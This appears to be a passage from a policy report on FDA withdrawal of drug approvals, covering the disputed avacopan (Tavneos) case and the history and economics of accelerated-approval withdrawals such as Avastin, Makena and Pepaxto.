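The original trial had raised concerns about avacopan's effect on the liver, and the first US label warned of the risk. By October 2024 the FDA had identified 76 cases of drug-induced liver injury worldwide. Of these patients, 54 were hospitalized and 8 died. Reviewers thought avacopan had probably caused 4 of the injuries and possibly caused the other 72. Seven patients had vanishing bile duct syndrome, which progressively destroys the small ducts that drain the liver and which nobody had expected from avacopan when the FDA approved it.

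Amgen's more recent count includes 31 reports of the syndrome by January 2026. Biopsies confirmed 15 of them, and nine of those 15 patients died. Of the 31 reports, 27 came from Japan and none from the United States or the European Union. This might be because of genetic differences, or because the Japanese label lacked until 2026 the detailed instructions for liver tests that the US label had always contained. Amgen put the overall rate of serious liver events at about 31 per 1,000 patient-years and said most were reversible changes in blood tests. The company counted only reported events, so the real rate is probably higher.

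The FDA proposed withdrawal because the drug lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness and because the application contained untrue statements. It did not use either of the safety grounds in section 505(e). The liver injuries matter to the effectiveness argument because a rare risk of death may be acceptable in a drug that controls a deadly disease, but not in one with no demonstrated benefit.

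The FDA was slow to act on the liver risk itself. Amgen says it proposed adding vanishing bile duct syndrome to the label in April 2024 and answered the agency's questions that November, but heard nothing more. The FDA warned the public on March 31, 2026, using data that were almost 18 months old. Amgen then changed the label on its own initiative, through a procedure that lets a sponsor strengthen a warning without waiting for approval. The new text took effect on May 29.

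### Amgen's defense

To answer the criticism of the trial, Amgen paid the Duke Clinical Research Institute to judge the outcomes of all 331 patients again. The institute had earlier re-examined the RECORD trial of rosiglitazone. Its reviewers didn't know which treatment the patients had taken or what the first committee had decided. They found sustained remission in 61.4 percent of avacopan patients and 52.4 percent of prednisone patients. The adjusted difference was 9.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, −0.3 to 19.9).

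So avacopan again failed to beat prednisone, though narrowly. Duke's one-sided P value was 0.0282, against a threshold of 0.025, and Amgen says one more patient would have made the difference. The two-sided equivalent is about 0.056, which lies between the original result and the one ChemoCentryx submitted. Before Duke finished, the FDA had said that no further analysis could rescue the trial, because people who keep reanalyzing the same data will eventually get a positive result. That objection is weaker against a blinded review of every patient than against the selective one in 2019. But Duke's result, the most favorable to Amgen since the FDA intervened, still doesn't meet the test the agency set in 2016.

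Amgen therefore relies mainly on non-inferiority, meaning that avacopan was not worse than prednisone by more than a set margin, in this case 20 percentage points. Avacopan easily passed this test at both week 26 and week 52. Patients on avacopan also took far less steroid, with a median reduction of 81 percent. Controlling the disease as well as prednisone does, with most of the steroids removed, would be a real benefit. Amgen pointed out that the FDA had approved rituximab for the same disease based on one non-inferiority trial with the same margin.

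The comparison with rituximab is imperfect. In that trial, rituximab replaced the main immune-suppressing drug, so patients who did well on it had probably benefited from it. In ADVOCATE, both groups received rituximab or cyclophosphamide. If those drugs produced most of the benefit, an inactive pill might also have come within 20 points of prednisone. Avacopan may well be better than an inactive pill, and the results somewhat favor it, but non-inferiority alone is weak evidence of that.

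Evidence from ordinary practice doesn't settle the question either. In a public summary of its case, Amgen (2026) cited a pooled analysis of 71 studies, in which 87 percent of avacopan patients were in remission after six months. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have reached remission on the other drugs alone. Another study compared avacopan users with patients on standard treatment and found 19 percent fewer relapses among the avacopan users, but the confidence interval ran from 41 percent fewer to 13 percent more.

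In its legal defense, Amgen argued that the FDA had not identified a single untrue statement in the application. It said ChemoCentryx had truthfully written that the database was locked on November 20, 2019, and had never written that there was only one lock or only one analysis. It also said the P value of 0.0132 was correct for the final data. In Amgen's view, an omission doesn't count because Congress wrote only "untrue" in this provision but "false or misleading" elsewhere in the statute. Amgen did call it unfortunate that ChemoCentryx hadn't told the FDA. It also noted that the agency cited only effectiveness in January and added the accusation of untrue statements after Amgen refused to withdraw the drug.

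The FDA can best reply by pointing to the trial report, which says that treatment assignments stayed hidden from the "study team" until the database had been cleaned and locked. The report mentioned only one lock, on November 20, and Bekker had seen the assignments before then. Amgen answered that the few people who checked the data were not part of the study team. That reading is strained, because one of them was the company's chief medical officer, but a judge might accept it. The FDA could win without this ground, because it needs only one, and its case on effectiveness doesn't depend on anyone having lied.

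Amgen asked the Commissioner to rule in its favor or, failing that, to hold a hearing before an advisory committee. It cited the Vanda decision and submitted declarations from a rheumatologist, a statistician and a liver specialist. About 3,500 Americans were taking avacopan in February 2026, and Amgen also quoted patients who credited the drug with saving their lives. Their accounts can't establish how they would have done on another treatment, but withdrawal would still be a loss for people who believe the drug is helping them.

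### Four regulators and one trial

Other regulators had also approved avacopan on the basis of ADVOCATE. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted its report of the trial on June 29, 2026. Around the same time, the European Medicines Agency's scientific committee recommended that the EU revoke the drug's authorization, according to Fierce Pharma's *Amgen hands in data package in hopes of FDA hearing*. The EU did so in early August. Kansteiner (2026), in *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*, reported that the European regulators then set out their concerns about the data in more detail.

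The United Kingdom's medicines regulator acted next, suspending supply of avacopan to new patients from September 1 because the trial could no longer be relied on to show that the drug works (MHRA, 2026). Existing patients can keep receiving it for six months while their doctors arrange other treatment, and the MHRA intends to revoke the authorization on March 1, 2027. Wexler reported in August, in *UK advocates prepare for potential withdrawal of AAV therapy*, that Vasculitis UK was already working with the health service on guidance for doctors.

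Canada's regulator, Health Canada, told doctors in July that it had asked for more evidence on avacopan. It found that evidence insufficient and announced in November that the drug would leave the market, according to Health Canada's *TAVNEOS (avacopan)*. No new patients should start the drug, but existing patients can get it until May 22, 2027. The license holder (a Vifor company) and its distributor drew up the transition plan at Health Canada's request.

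As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the FDA had ruled on Amgen's request for a hearing. Under the procedure described in FDA's *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS*, the drug stays on the market until Amgen removes it or the Commissioner orders its removal. American doctors could therefore still start new patients on the drug while Britain and Canada were phasing it out.

This difference comes more from what has to happen before a regulator's conclusion takes effect than from the legal standards. The MHRA concluded that the evidence no longer supported a positive balance of benefits and risks, and the FDA's drug center reached much the same conclusion. In the EU, a committee of scientists considers the company's arguments and gives an opinion, and the European Commission then issues a decision that binds every member state. The company can ask the committee to reconsider,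 but it has no right to a trial-like hearing before the decision. It can sue afterwards, but a lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend the decision. The MHRA likewise took expert advice, heard from patients and doctors, and decided for itself. In the United States, the drug center that assessed the evidence can only propose withdrawal, and the sponsor can demand a further proceeding before the Commissioner decides.

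Britain and Canada also made it easier to decide quickly by treating new and existing patients differently. Acting early does less harm when a regulator can stop new prescriptions at once and give current patients six months to change treatment. The FDA can delay when a withdrawal takes effect, but only after it has decided to withdraw the drug. Until then, it can do little about new patients except advise their doctors, unless it imposes restrictions through a separate process such as a REMS.

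How a withdrawal proceeds also depends on the sponsor. Vifor's companies helped plan the drug's withdrawal from the Canadian market, while in the United States Amgen is defending the drug, which earned it $459 million worldwide in 2025, according to MedCity News' *Amgen Turns to an Independent Review to Defend Rare Disease Drug*.

But the right to a hearing explains only part of the American delay. Nine months passed between the FDA's first questions to Amgen in July 2025 and its proposal in April 2026, although Amgen had confirmed the main facts early in that period. The commissioner decides on Amgen's hearing, and the agency's leadership has changed repeatedly since the proposal. The commissioner and the head of the drug center both left in May 2026. On December 1, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported that the agency would again have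 a temporary leader, and that some analysts expected no permanent one for the rest of President Trump's term.

A second trial could show whether avacopan works. When the FDA approved the drug, it required a safety study of 300 patients that also measures effectiveness. When the agency made its proposal four and a half years later, in April 2026, the study had enrolled 21 patients, according to the most recent annual report.

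## Accelerated approval and confirmatory trials

Avacopan had an ordinary approval, so Amgen could demand the full withdrawal procedure before losing it. A sponsor with accelerated approval has less protection. It may sell its drug years before anyone knows whether patients benefit, and in return it must run a trial to find out and accept a quicker withdrawal if the drug fails.

### The terms of the bargain

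The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, when people with AIDS were dying while ordinary trials were still running. Congress wrote it into law in 1997. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, a drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition to qualify, and the FDA must consider how severe and rare the condition is and whether other treatments exist.

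The sponsor then has to show that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint, such as tumor shrinkage, that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". Clinical benefit means that patients live longer, feel better, or function better. The sponsor may instead use an intermediate clinical endpoint, an early improvement in the patient's condition that probably leads to a more important one. Short-term relief from a chronic disease can count if it is likely to last.

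The FDA's draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) holds drugs given accelerated approval to the same legal standard of substantial evidence as any others. But the evidence only has to establish an effect on a surrogate endpoint. A good trial can show convincingly that a drug shrinks tumors without showing whether it helps patients live longer.

The best support for a surrogate comes from trials of other treatments in which bigger changes in the surrogate went with bigger improvements for patients. For rare diseases such trials often don't exist, and the FDA has to rely more on its understanding of the biology. Correlation alone can mislead. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the extra beats. When investigators later compared two of these drugs with placebo, the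 drugs suppressed the beats, but more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on placebo.

A surrogate can also predict the benefit correctly and miss the harm. Suppose a drug shrinks tumors in 30 of 100 patients, and each of those patients lives six months longer. The average gain across all 100 is 1.8 months. If the drug also kills five patients at the start of treatment who would otherwise have lived two years, the average loss is 1.2 months, so the drug still extends life by 0.6 months on average. But if shrinkage adds only three months, the average gain falls to 0.9 months and the drug does more harm than good, even though the tumor scans would look the same.

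The "reasonably likely" standard gives the FDA a lot of discretion. In *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026), Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond describe the case of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in which patients lack the muscle protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought that raising dystrophin to at least 10 percent of its normal level would be reasonably likely to help. In the trials, it reached less than 1 percent, and patients did no better on a walking test. The FDA approved the drug anyway in 2016. Its sponsor, Sarepta, missed the deadline for confirmatory data and was still selling the drug ten years after approval.

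After approval, the sponsor must run the confirmatory trial, which normally measures clinical benefit directly. The label must state that the benefit is uncertain. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA lifts the requirement and the approval becomes a traditional one, which people in the field call "converting." If it doesn't, the agency may withdraw the approval.

The law allows withdrawal if the sponsor fails to run the required trial with due diligence, the trial fails to verify the benefit, other evidence leaves the drug's safety or effectiveness unproven, or the drug's promotion is false or misleading. According to FDA Law Blog's *When is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence* (2025), the due diligence ground dates from the original regulations. The FDA takes it to mean that the sponsor must commit enough resources to get an answer as soon as possible. In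 principle, then, the agency can withdraw a drug because the sponsor hasn't tested it properly, without proving that it doesn't work.

Withdrawing a drug because its benefit is unconfirmed is difficult in practice. In 2010 the FDA proposed to withdraw midodrine, which treats a form of low blood pressure, because no trial had verified its benefit in the 14 years since its accelerated approval. Patients and doctors objected strongly, and the drug stayed on the market. By then people depended on it, and the agency had no evidence either that it worked or that it was useless.

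Confirmatory trials often run late. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a 2022 report by government inspectors, which found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials were past the trials' original completion dates. Approval makes a trial harder to finish, because few patients will risk getting a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. Cancer researchers often avoid this problem by running the confirmatory trial in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, for whom the drug isn't yet approved.

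Most sponsors whose trials fail agree to withdraw. By April 2026, only three had contested the FDA's proposal through to a decision, and all three lost.

### Avastin: a benefit that shrank

Genentech's bevacizumab (Avastin) blocks the growth of the blood vessels that feed tumors. The E2100 trial tested it in 722 patients with metastatic breast cancer. Half took the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel alone and half took it with bevacizumab. The main measure was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Its median was 5.8 months with paclitaxel alone and 11.3 months with bevacizumab added, but the patients on bevacizumab did not live significantly longer. The FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval, but the agency granted accelerated approval in February 2008.

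Two confirmatory trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1, then tested bevacizumab against placebo in nearly 2,000 patients who were taking other chemotherapy. The drug added roughly one to three months of progression-free survival, but again patients did not live longer. The FDA judged the benefit too small to justify the drug's side effects, which included bleeding, heart failure and holes in the bowel. Kaltenboeck and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the confirmatory trials showed no benefit even in progression-free survival.

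Genentech submitted the results in November 2009, and the FDA's drug center proposed withdrawal in December 2010. At a public hearing in June 2011, the company argued that bevacizumab might work best with paclitaxel, which neither confirmatory trial had used in its standard form. It offered to run a new trial of that combination if the FDA left the approval in place meanwhile. Margaret Hamburg, then the FDA commissioner, refused and withdrew the approval for breast cancer in November 2011.

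Genentech's argument was reasonable, and its parent company, Roche, later tested it in the MERiDiAN trial. Adding bevacizumab to paclitaxel lengthened median progression-free survival from 8.8 to 11.0 months, less than half the gain in E2100. If Hamburg had accepted the offer, the drug would have kept its approval for several more years based on the trial that had overstated its benefit. After the withdrawal, bevacizumab remained on sale for other cancers, and doctors could still legally prescribe it for breast cancer, though without the FDA's endorsement.

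### Makena: four years from failed trial to withdrawal

Makena, a synthetic form of the hormone progesterone, was supposed to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one premature baby. In the original trial, 463 women received weekly injections of the drug or a placebo. About 37 percent of the women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent on placebo. Delaying birth should make babies healthier, but the trial was too small to show that it did. The FDA therefore granted accelerated approval in February 2011 and required a second trial.

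That trial, PROLONG, enrolled 1,708 women, two thirds of whom got the drug. Of the women who got the drug, 11.0 percent gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent of those who got a placebo. Between 5 and 6 percent of the babies in each group became seriously ill or died.

PROLONG had started in 2009, before the approval, but didn't finish until 2018. American doctors were already using the drug, so few of their patients would accept a placebo, and the investigators found about three quarters of the participants abroad, mostly in Russia and Ukraine. The women in PROLONG were at much lower risk than those in the first trial. Only about 22 percent of those on placebo gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent in the earlier trial. The sponsor, AMAG Pharmaceuticals (later part of Covis), relied mainly on this difference to argue that the drug might still help American women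 at high risk, many of them Black. It added that these women had no other approved treatment.

The difference in risk was real, but it doesn't show that Makena works. PROLONG found no sign of a benefit among its higher-risk participants or its American ones, though these groups were small. The placebo group's 55 percent rate of early delivery in the first trial was also suspiciously high. When planning that trial, its investigators had expected about 37 percent, roughly the rate in the group that took the drug. The original result may therefore have come more from bad luck in the placebo group than from any effect of Makena.

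Gaffney (2024) gives the timeline in *Accelerated Removal*. The PROLONG results appeared in March 2019, and that October the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawal in October 2020 and AMAG appealed in December, but the FDA did not choose an official to handle the case until August 2021. In October 2022, a second advisory committee voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. Covis offered to give up the approval in March 2023 but wanted months to wind down sales. The FDA refused and withdrew the approval on April 6.

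Gaffney calculates that the process took 914 days from proposal to decision, more than four times as long as the FDA had taken to approve the drug. The COVID-19 pandemic caused part of the delay, since some of the officials responsible were also overseeing vaccines. Makena also had few known safety problems, which made the case less urgent. Meanwhile, women were still getting weekly injections four years after a large trial had found the drug ineffective.

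### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022, in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). The immediate cause was the accelerated approval of aducanumab (Aduhelm), a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, the FDA's advisers were not convinced by the evidence that the drug slowed mental decline. The agency approved it anyway in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Three of the advisers then resigned.

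Congress wanted confirmatory trials to start earlier, so the FDA may now require a trial to be under way before it approves a drug. By the day of approval, the agency must set conditions for the trial, such as enrollment targets and a completion date. Sponsors must report their progress about every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA publishes the information. Under a separate provision of the U.S. Code, the agency can make a sponsor notify prescribing doctors if it misses a deadline without a satisfactory reason.

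The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) explains how the agency intends to apply the new power. A trial will generally count as under way if it has begun enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date, and is moving fast enough to meet it. PROLONG had begun enrolling before Makena's approval and still took nine years, so requiring only that a trial had started would have achieved little. If the FDA expects enrollment to be especially difficult once the drug is on sale, it may require full enrollment before approval.

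The agency allows exceptions, such as when a trial must wait for an outbreak of an infectious disease or when a disease is very rare. In September 2025 it granted accelerated approval to elamipretide for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder that fewer than 150 Americans have, though the sponsor did not have to begin enrolling patients in its confirmatory trial until early 2026. The sponsor, a small company, had planned to fund the trial with money that approval would bring in. Without the exception, the agency probably would not have approved the drug, and the trial might not have taken place.

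FDORA also replaced the withdrawal procedure. Under the older law, in the U.S. Code (2013), a sponsor was entitled to an informal hearing, which for Avastin and Makena meant a public meeting before an advisory committee. Now the FDA must give notice and an explanation, offer a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy, and consider a written appeal. The official who decides the appeal must not have worked on the proposal, and must not report to anyone who did, other than the commissioner. The public can comment, and the FDA must publish a response. The sponsor can demand an advisory committee only if one hasn't already considered the withdrawal.

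Congress also reworded the third ground for withdrawal, making it easier to prove. In 2013 the evidence had to demonstrate that the drug "is not safe or effective". It now has to demonstrate only that the drug is "not shown to be" safe or effective, which is closer to the standard for ordinary approvals.

In its 2024 draft, the FDA plans to hold an advisory committee meeting before it proposes a withdrawal. The sponsor then generally has 30 days to appeal, and normally can't rely on data it could have shown the committee but didn't. The evidence is still discussed in public, at a point where the discussion no longer delays a decision. But neither Congress nor the draft sets a deadline for the decision, and the sponsor can keep selling the drug until the FDA makes it. The FDA still listed both guidance documents as drafts in the spring of 2026, and there is no sign that it has finalized either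 since.

### Pepaxto: the new procedure in use

The FDA first used the new procedure against melphalan flufenamide (Pepaxto), a drug from the Swedish company Oncopeptides for multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. The agency had granted it accelerated approval in February 2021 for patients whose cancer had resisted at least four earlier treatments. The evidence came from a trial with no control group, in which the cancer responded in about 24 percent of 97 such patients, for a median of 4.2 months.

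The confirmatory trial, OCEAN, produced results within months of the approval. It randomly assigned 495 patients to take dexamethasone with either Pepaxto or pomalidomide, an established myeloma drug. Pepaxto patients went about two months longer before their cancer progressed, but this difference was not statistically significant in the planned analysis. They died about five months sooner. The survival difference could have been due to chance, but the result gave no reason to choose Pepaxto over pomalidomide.

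Oncopeptides argued that the trial had met its goal for progression-free survival. It also said that survival in the pomalidomide group had varied greatly with age, so the overall comparison was misleading. As Genentech had done, it proposed keeping the approval, perhaps for a narrower group of patients, while it ran more trials. According to Troutman's *Accelerated Approval Process Is Not Without Risk* (2024), the FDA replied that the company had devised its preferred analysis after seeing the data, and that even this analysis showed worse survival.

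A narrower use was plausible. European regulators had approved the drug in August 2022, after seeing the OCEAN results, but excluded patients whose cancer had returned within three years of a stem cell transplant. The next month, the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 2 that the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks for its approved use. *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024) explains that the official who decided the appeal ruled a narrower use irrelevant, because the only legal question was whether the drug should keep its existing approval.

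That official was Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's biologics center and had not been involved in the case. The drug center proposed withdrawal on July 7, 2023. Oncopeptides appeared before Marks at a two-hour online meeting on October 2, and he withdrew the approval on February 23, 2024.

| | Avastin (breast cancer) | Makena | Pepaxto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | February 2008 | February 2011 | February 2021 |
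| Confirmatory results published or sent to the FDA | November 2009 | March 2019 | May 2021 |
| Proposal to withdraw | December 2010 | October 2020 | July 2023 |
| Final decision | November 2011 | April 2023 | February 2024 |
| From results to proposal | 13 months | 19 months | 26 months |
| From proposal to decision | 11 months | 30 months | 7 months |

Kaltenboeck and colleagues credit FDORA with the faster decision on Pepaxto. The new procedure surely helped, because it spared the FDA a second advisory committee meeting. But Pepaxto was also an easier case. Oncopeptides had stopped marketing the drug in the United States, few members of the public commented, and the trial suggested that the drug shortened lives. The seven months also exclude the 26 months the FDA took to propose withdrawal after the trial results. That was longer than for either of the other drugs, and it brought the whole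 process to nearly three years. Oncopeptides caused some of this delay by asking the FDA to withdraw the approval in October 2021 and then changing its mind three months later. Even so, more than nine months passed between the advisers' vote and the proposal.

Avastin's withdrawal took two years in total, even though it followed the old rules and included a public hearing. A regulator's hesitation can evidently add more time than a faster procedure saves.

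### Withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

Sponsors have given up several more accelerated approvals since Pepaxto without contesting the withdrawals. One was for tazemetostat (Tazverik), which the FDA approved in 2020 for follicular lymphoma and for epithelioid sarcoma, a rare cancer of soft tissue. In the confirmatory trial, lymphoma patients took two standard drugs with either tazemetostat or a placebo. In March 2026 the trial's independent monitors reported that some patients had developed new blood cancers. Deo (2026), in *Ipsen Voluntarily Withdraws Tazverik After Confirmatory Trial*, gives the rate as 5.7 percent with tazemetostat and zero without it.

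The sponsor, Ipsen (2026), announced on March 9 that it was withdrawing tazemetostat (Tazverik) immediately, according to BioPharma Dive. The FDA had concluded that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Alerts on Increased Blood Cancer Risk with Tazverik*. Lenalidomide, one of the standard drugs in the trial, can itself cause second cancers, but both groups took it, so it can't alone explain the difference in second cancers between them. Tazemetostat had been on sale for six years, and without a control group doctors might have taken much longer to notice the new cancers, since lymphoma patients are prone to them anyway. Sarcoma patients also lost access to the drug, although the trial had not included them.

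In April 2026 the FDA also removed lymphoma from the approved uses of selinexor (Xpovio), at the sponsor's request. BioCentury's *FDA's April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026) described this as the first withdrawal of an accelerated approval in cancer since 2024. The drug is still on sale for multiple myeloma.

Obeticholic acid (Ocaliva), for a liver disease called primary biliary cholangitis, took longer to come off the market. Its confirmatory trial failed to show fewer deaths or liver transplants. In 2024, after its advisers had found the evidence inadequate, the FDA refused to convert the drug's accelerated approval to full approval, but it didn't propose withdrawal. The sponsor, Intercept, pointed out that some patients had left the placebo group to take the marketed drug, which would hide a real benefit. Intercept also had a comparison with untreated patients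 outside the trial, and obeticholic acid looked much better there. But that comparison wasn't randomized, so it couldn't replace the failed trial. In 2025 the FDA identified further safety problems and asked Intercept to withdraw the drug, and Intercept agreed.

### How often the promised benefit appears

By May 2024 the FDA had granted 315 accelerated approvals, counting each use of a drug separately. Troutman reports that sponsors had verified the benefit of 171 (54 percent) and that 41 (13 percent) had been withdrawn. The other 103 were still pending. Among the approvals with an outcome, about four in five had been verified. That proportion may fall, because some of the pending approvals are old and their sponsors have struggled to produce good results.

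The FDA's *Withdrawn*, a list of cancer uses that have lost accelerated approval, contains 31 entries from before 2026. Half had been approved for at least 3.8 years. The shortest approval lasted 16 months and the longest more than 12 years. The agency became much more active after it began a review of overdue cancer approvals, and 23 of the 31 withdrawals date from 2021 to 2024. *Industry-wide accelerated approval review yields four withdrawals* (Mezher, 2021) reports that the review led four large companies to give up uses of their drugs within a few months.

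Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time from accelerated to full approval for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. If the analysis groups drugs by the year of their accelerated approval, much of that improvement could be an illusion, because drugs that were slow to convert to full approval would be missing from the later average. A drug approved in 2022, for example, would count only if it had converted within two years. The FDA's *Verified Clinical Benefit* lists some later conversions, including one use of nivolumab (Opdivo) that the agency converted in March 2026, almost ten years after its accelerated approval.

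Conversion also doesn't always mean that patients live longer or better. In a 2024 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed the 46 cancer uses that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, which gave each one more than five years to produce results. The FDA had converted 29 (63 percent), 10 had been withdrawn, and 7 were unresolved. But only 20 (43 percent) had shown an improvement in survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial. Among all 48 conversions of approvals from 2013 to 2023, 19 were based on longer survival and 21 on progression-free survival. Most of the others were based on tumor response, which in many cases had been the original surrogate.

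This doesn't prove that the remaining drugs are useless. Doctors often switch control-group patients to the new drug when they get worse, because withholding it seems wrong. Both groups then benefit, and the difference in survival shrinks. A delay in the cancer's growth can also matter to patients if it postpones pain or harsher treatment. But a drug that does nothing for survival would produce the same result, and a sponsor that wants to show better quality of life can measure it.

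The FDA has sometimes converted accelerated approvals to full approvals on weak results. In 2017 it gave bevacizumab full approval for glioblastoma, a brain cancer, after a trial showed that it delayed the cancer's growth but did not lengthen survival. The FDA had rejected similar evidence for breast cancer, but glioblastoma patients had few alternatives, which may justify the difference. Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, failed the main test in its confirmatory trial, beating placebo by 0.65 points on a 34-point scale of movement. The FDA converted its approval for patients who could still walk and extended accelerated approval to those who couldn't, and several patients later died of liver failure.

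Accelerated approval has also brought effective drugs to patients sooner. The early HIV drugs came through this route, as did imatinib (Gleevec), which turned chronic myeloid leukemia from a usually fatal disease into one that most patients live with for decades. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022. The average gain is three and a half months per patient, which probably combines large gains for some with little or nothing for many others. They also report Merck's claim that patients got pembrolizumab (Keytruda) about three years earlier than they would have through an ordinary approval. That may be an overestimate, since the FDA granted full approval in melanoma, the drug's first use, only 15 months after the accelerated one. But even 15 months mattered a great deal to patients with advanced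 melanoma, who often died within a year at the time.

The FDA could withdraw drugs faster without losing these gains, which depend on fast approval. Withdrawing Makena two years sooner would not have delayed imatinib. Withdrawing a drug too quickly does carry some risk, because a failed trial may have tested it in the wrong patients. Gefitinib (Iressa) lost its accelerated approval for lung cancer in 2012 and was approved again in 2015 for patients with a particular mutation, in whom it works well. Doctors also don't always wait for the FDA to act. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) reported that, for cancer drugs that stayed on the market for other uses, prescribing fell once a confirmatory trial had failed.

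Accelerated approval obliges the sponsor to find out whether the drug helps. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study which found that most adult cancer approvals of the past two decades were ordinary approvals that extended an existing drug to new uses on the basis of surrogate endpoints. Those approvals don't automatically require a confirmatory trial, and if the surrogate proves misleading, the FDA has to use the slower procedure that Amgen is now contesting to withdraw the approval.

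## What delay is worth to a sponsor

Because a drug usually stays on sale until the FDA decides, its sponsor may have good reason to fight a case it expects to lose. Gaffney points out that Makena's sponsor gained years of extra sales this way.

### When contesting pays

Suppose a drug earns its sponsor a profit of m dollars a month, and contesting the withdrawal keeps it on the market for t extra months. The sponsor pays L in legal costs. The extra sales also expose it to fines and damages, and D is their expected amount, meaning each possible payment multiplied by its probability. R is the future profit the sponsor expects to lose because the FDA, doctors and insurers trust it less. Contesting pays if:

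m × t > L + D + R

The right side should include only the costs that the contest adds. People the drug has already injured may sue whether or not the sponsor keeps selling it, so their claims give the sponsor little reason to stop.

Suppose a hypothetical drug earns $30 million a month in profit and the dispute over withdrawing it lasts 24 months, giving the sponsor $720 million in extra profit. The sponsor spends $40 million on lawyers and loses $100 million through damaged trust. Each extra month of sales also adds $10 million in expected fines and damages, or $240 million in all. These costs total $380 million, so the sponsor ends up $340 million ahead even though it loses the case. If the FDA decided in seven months, as it did with Pepaxto, profit and costs would both be $210 million and the sponsor would gain nothing. For the sponsor to gain nothing from a 24-month dispute, expected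 fines and damages would have to rise from $240 million to $580 million.

The sponsor might also win. If the hypothetical drug would earn another $2 billion over the rest of its life, a 10 percent chance of saving it is worth $200 million, which would justify even a seven-month contest. The hope of winning probably explains why Oncopeptides fought for Pepaxto after it had stopped marketing the drug in the United States and had no sales there to protect. Gaffney expects future sponsors to copy the fallback argument from the Makena and Pepaxto cases, that the FDA should at least preserve a narrower use. The argument takes little effort to add and gives the sponsor a second chance to keep some approved use.

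Sponsors have a similar financial incentive not to finish confirmatory trials. Accelerated approval already lets them sell the drug, so a good result mostly lets them keep selling it, while a bad one may end sales. If the hypothetical drug's trial has a 20 percent chance of failing, postponing the result for a year protects $72 million in expected profit (20 percent of $360 million). Some sponsors do want a quick answer, because a good result can persuade doubtful doctors and insurers.

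### Public spending on unconfirmed drugs

In 2022, the US health department's inspector general counted 35 accelerated approvals with overdue confirmatory trials. Four had trials that were between five and nearly 12 years late, according to the inspector general's report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. The 35 approvals were for 18 drugs, on which Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021, by the inspector general's estimate.

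That averages $250 million per drug per year, though a few big sellers probably account for much of the total. The FDA can fine a sponsor at most $10 million in one proceeding for neglecting a required safety study, which equals about two weeks of such spending. Congress set that limit for safety studies, not confirmatory trials, but it gives a sense of how small the fines are next to the sales.

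The $18 billion does not measure waste, because an overdue trial may still find that the drug works, and patients who didn't take it would have needed another treatment, which also costs money. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, allowed for both. They examined 90 cancer uses that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. For each, they estimated how many Medicare patients had started the drug before the FDA converted or withdrew the approval, or by the end of 2020 if it had done neither. They used trial results to estimate how much longer those patients lived, and subtracted the cost of standard treatment from the cost of the new drug.

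By this method, early access cost Medicare an additional $20.1 billion and gave about 179,000 patients a total of about 76,000 extra years of life. Three uses accounted for 68 percent of the gain. Medicare spent $11.9 billion of the total on uses with no demonstrated survival benefit and $2.9 billion on uses that later lost their approval.

The $2.9 billion comes closest to measuring what sponsors earned from drugs that failed, but much of it may date from before the trials reported. Sponsors must have earned less than that from delay after the bad results. The $11.9 billion includes drugs that may have postponed symptoms without lengthening life. On the other hand, the study covers only Medicare spending on cancer drugs. An earlier study, described in FDAnews' *Study Says Medicare Wasted $224 Million on Drugs Lacking Proven Benefit*, examined ten cancer uses that the FDA had re-evaluated.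 Medicare spent $569 million on them from 2017 to 2019, including $224 million on uses that sponsors gave up or that the agency's advisers wanted withdrawn.

### What rofecoxib earned Merck and what it cost

Rofecoxib had worldwide sales of $2.5 billion in 2003, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*, and Merck's shares fell 27 percent the day it announced the withdrawal. Reuters (2004) reported that Merck expected the withdrawal to reduce that year's profit by 50 to 55 cents a share. That was about a sixth of the profit Merck would otherwise have earned, although it lost only the last three months of the drug's sales. Merck's *2004 Annual Report* estimates those lost sales at $700 to $750 million and customer returns at another $492 million.

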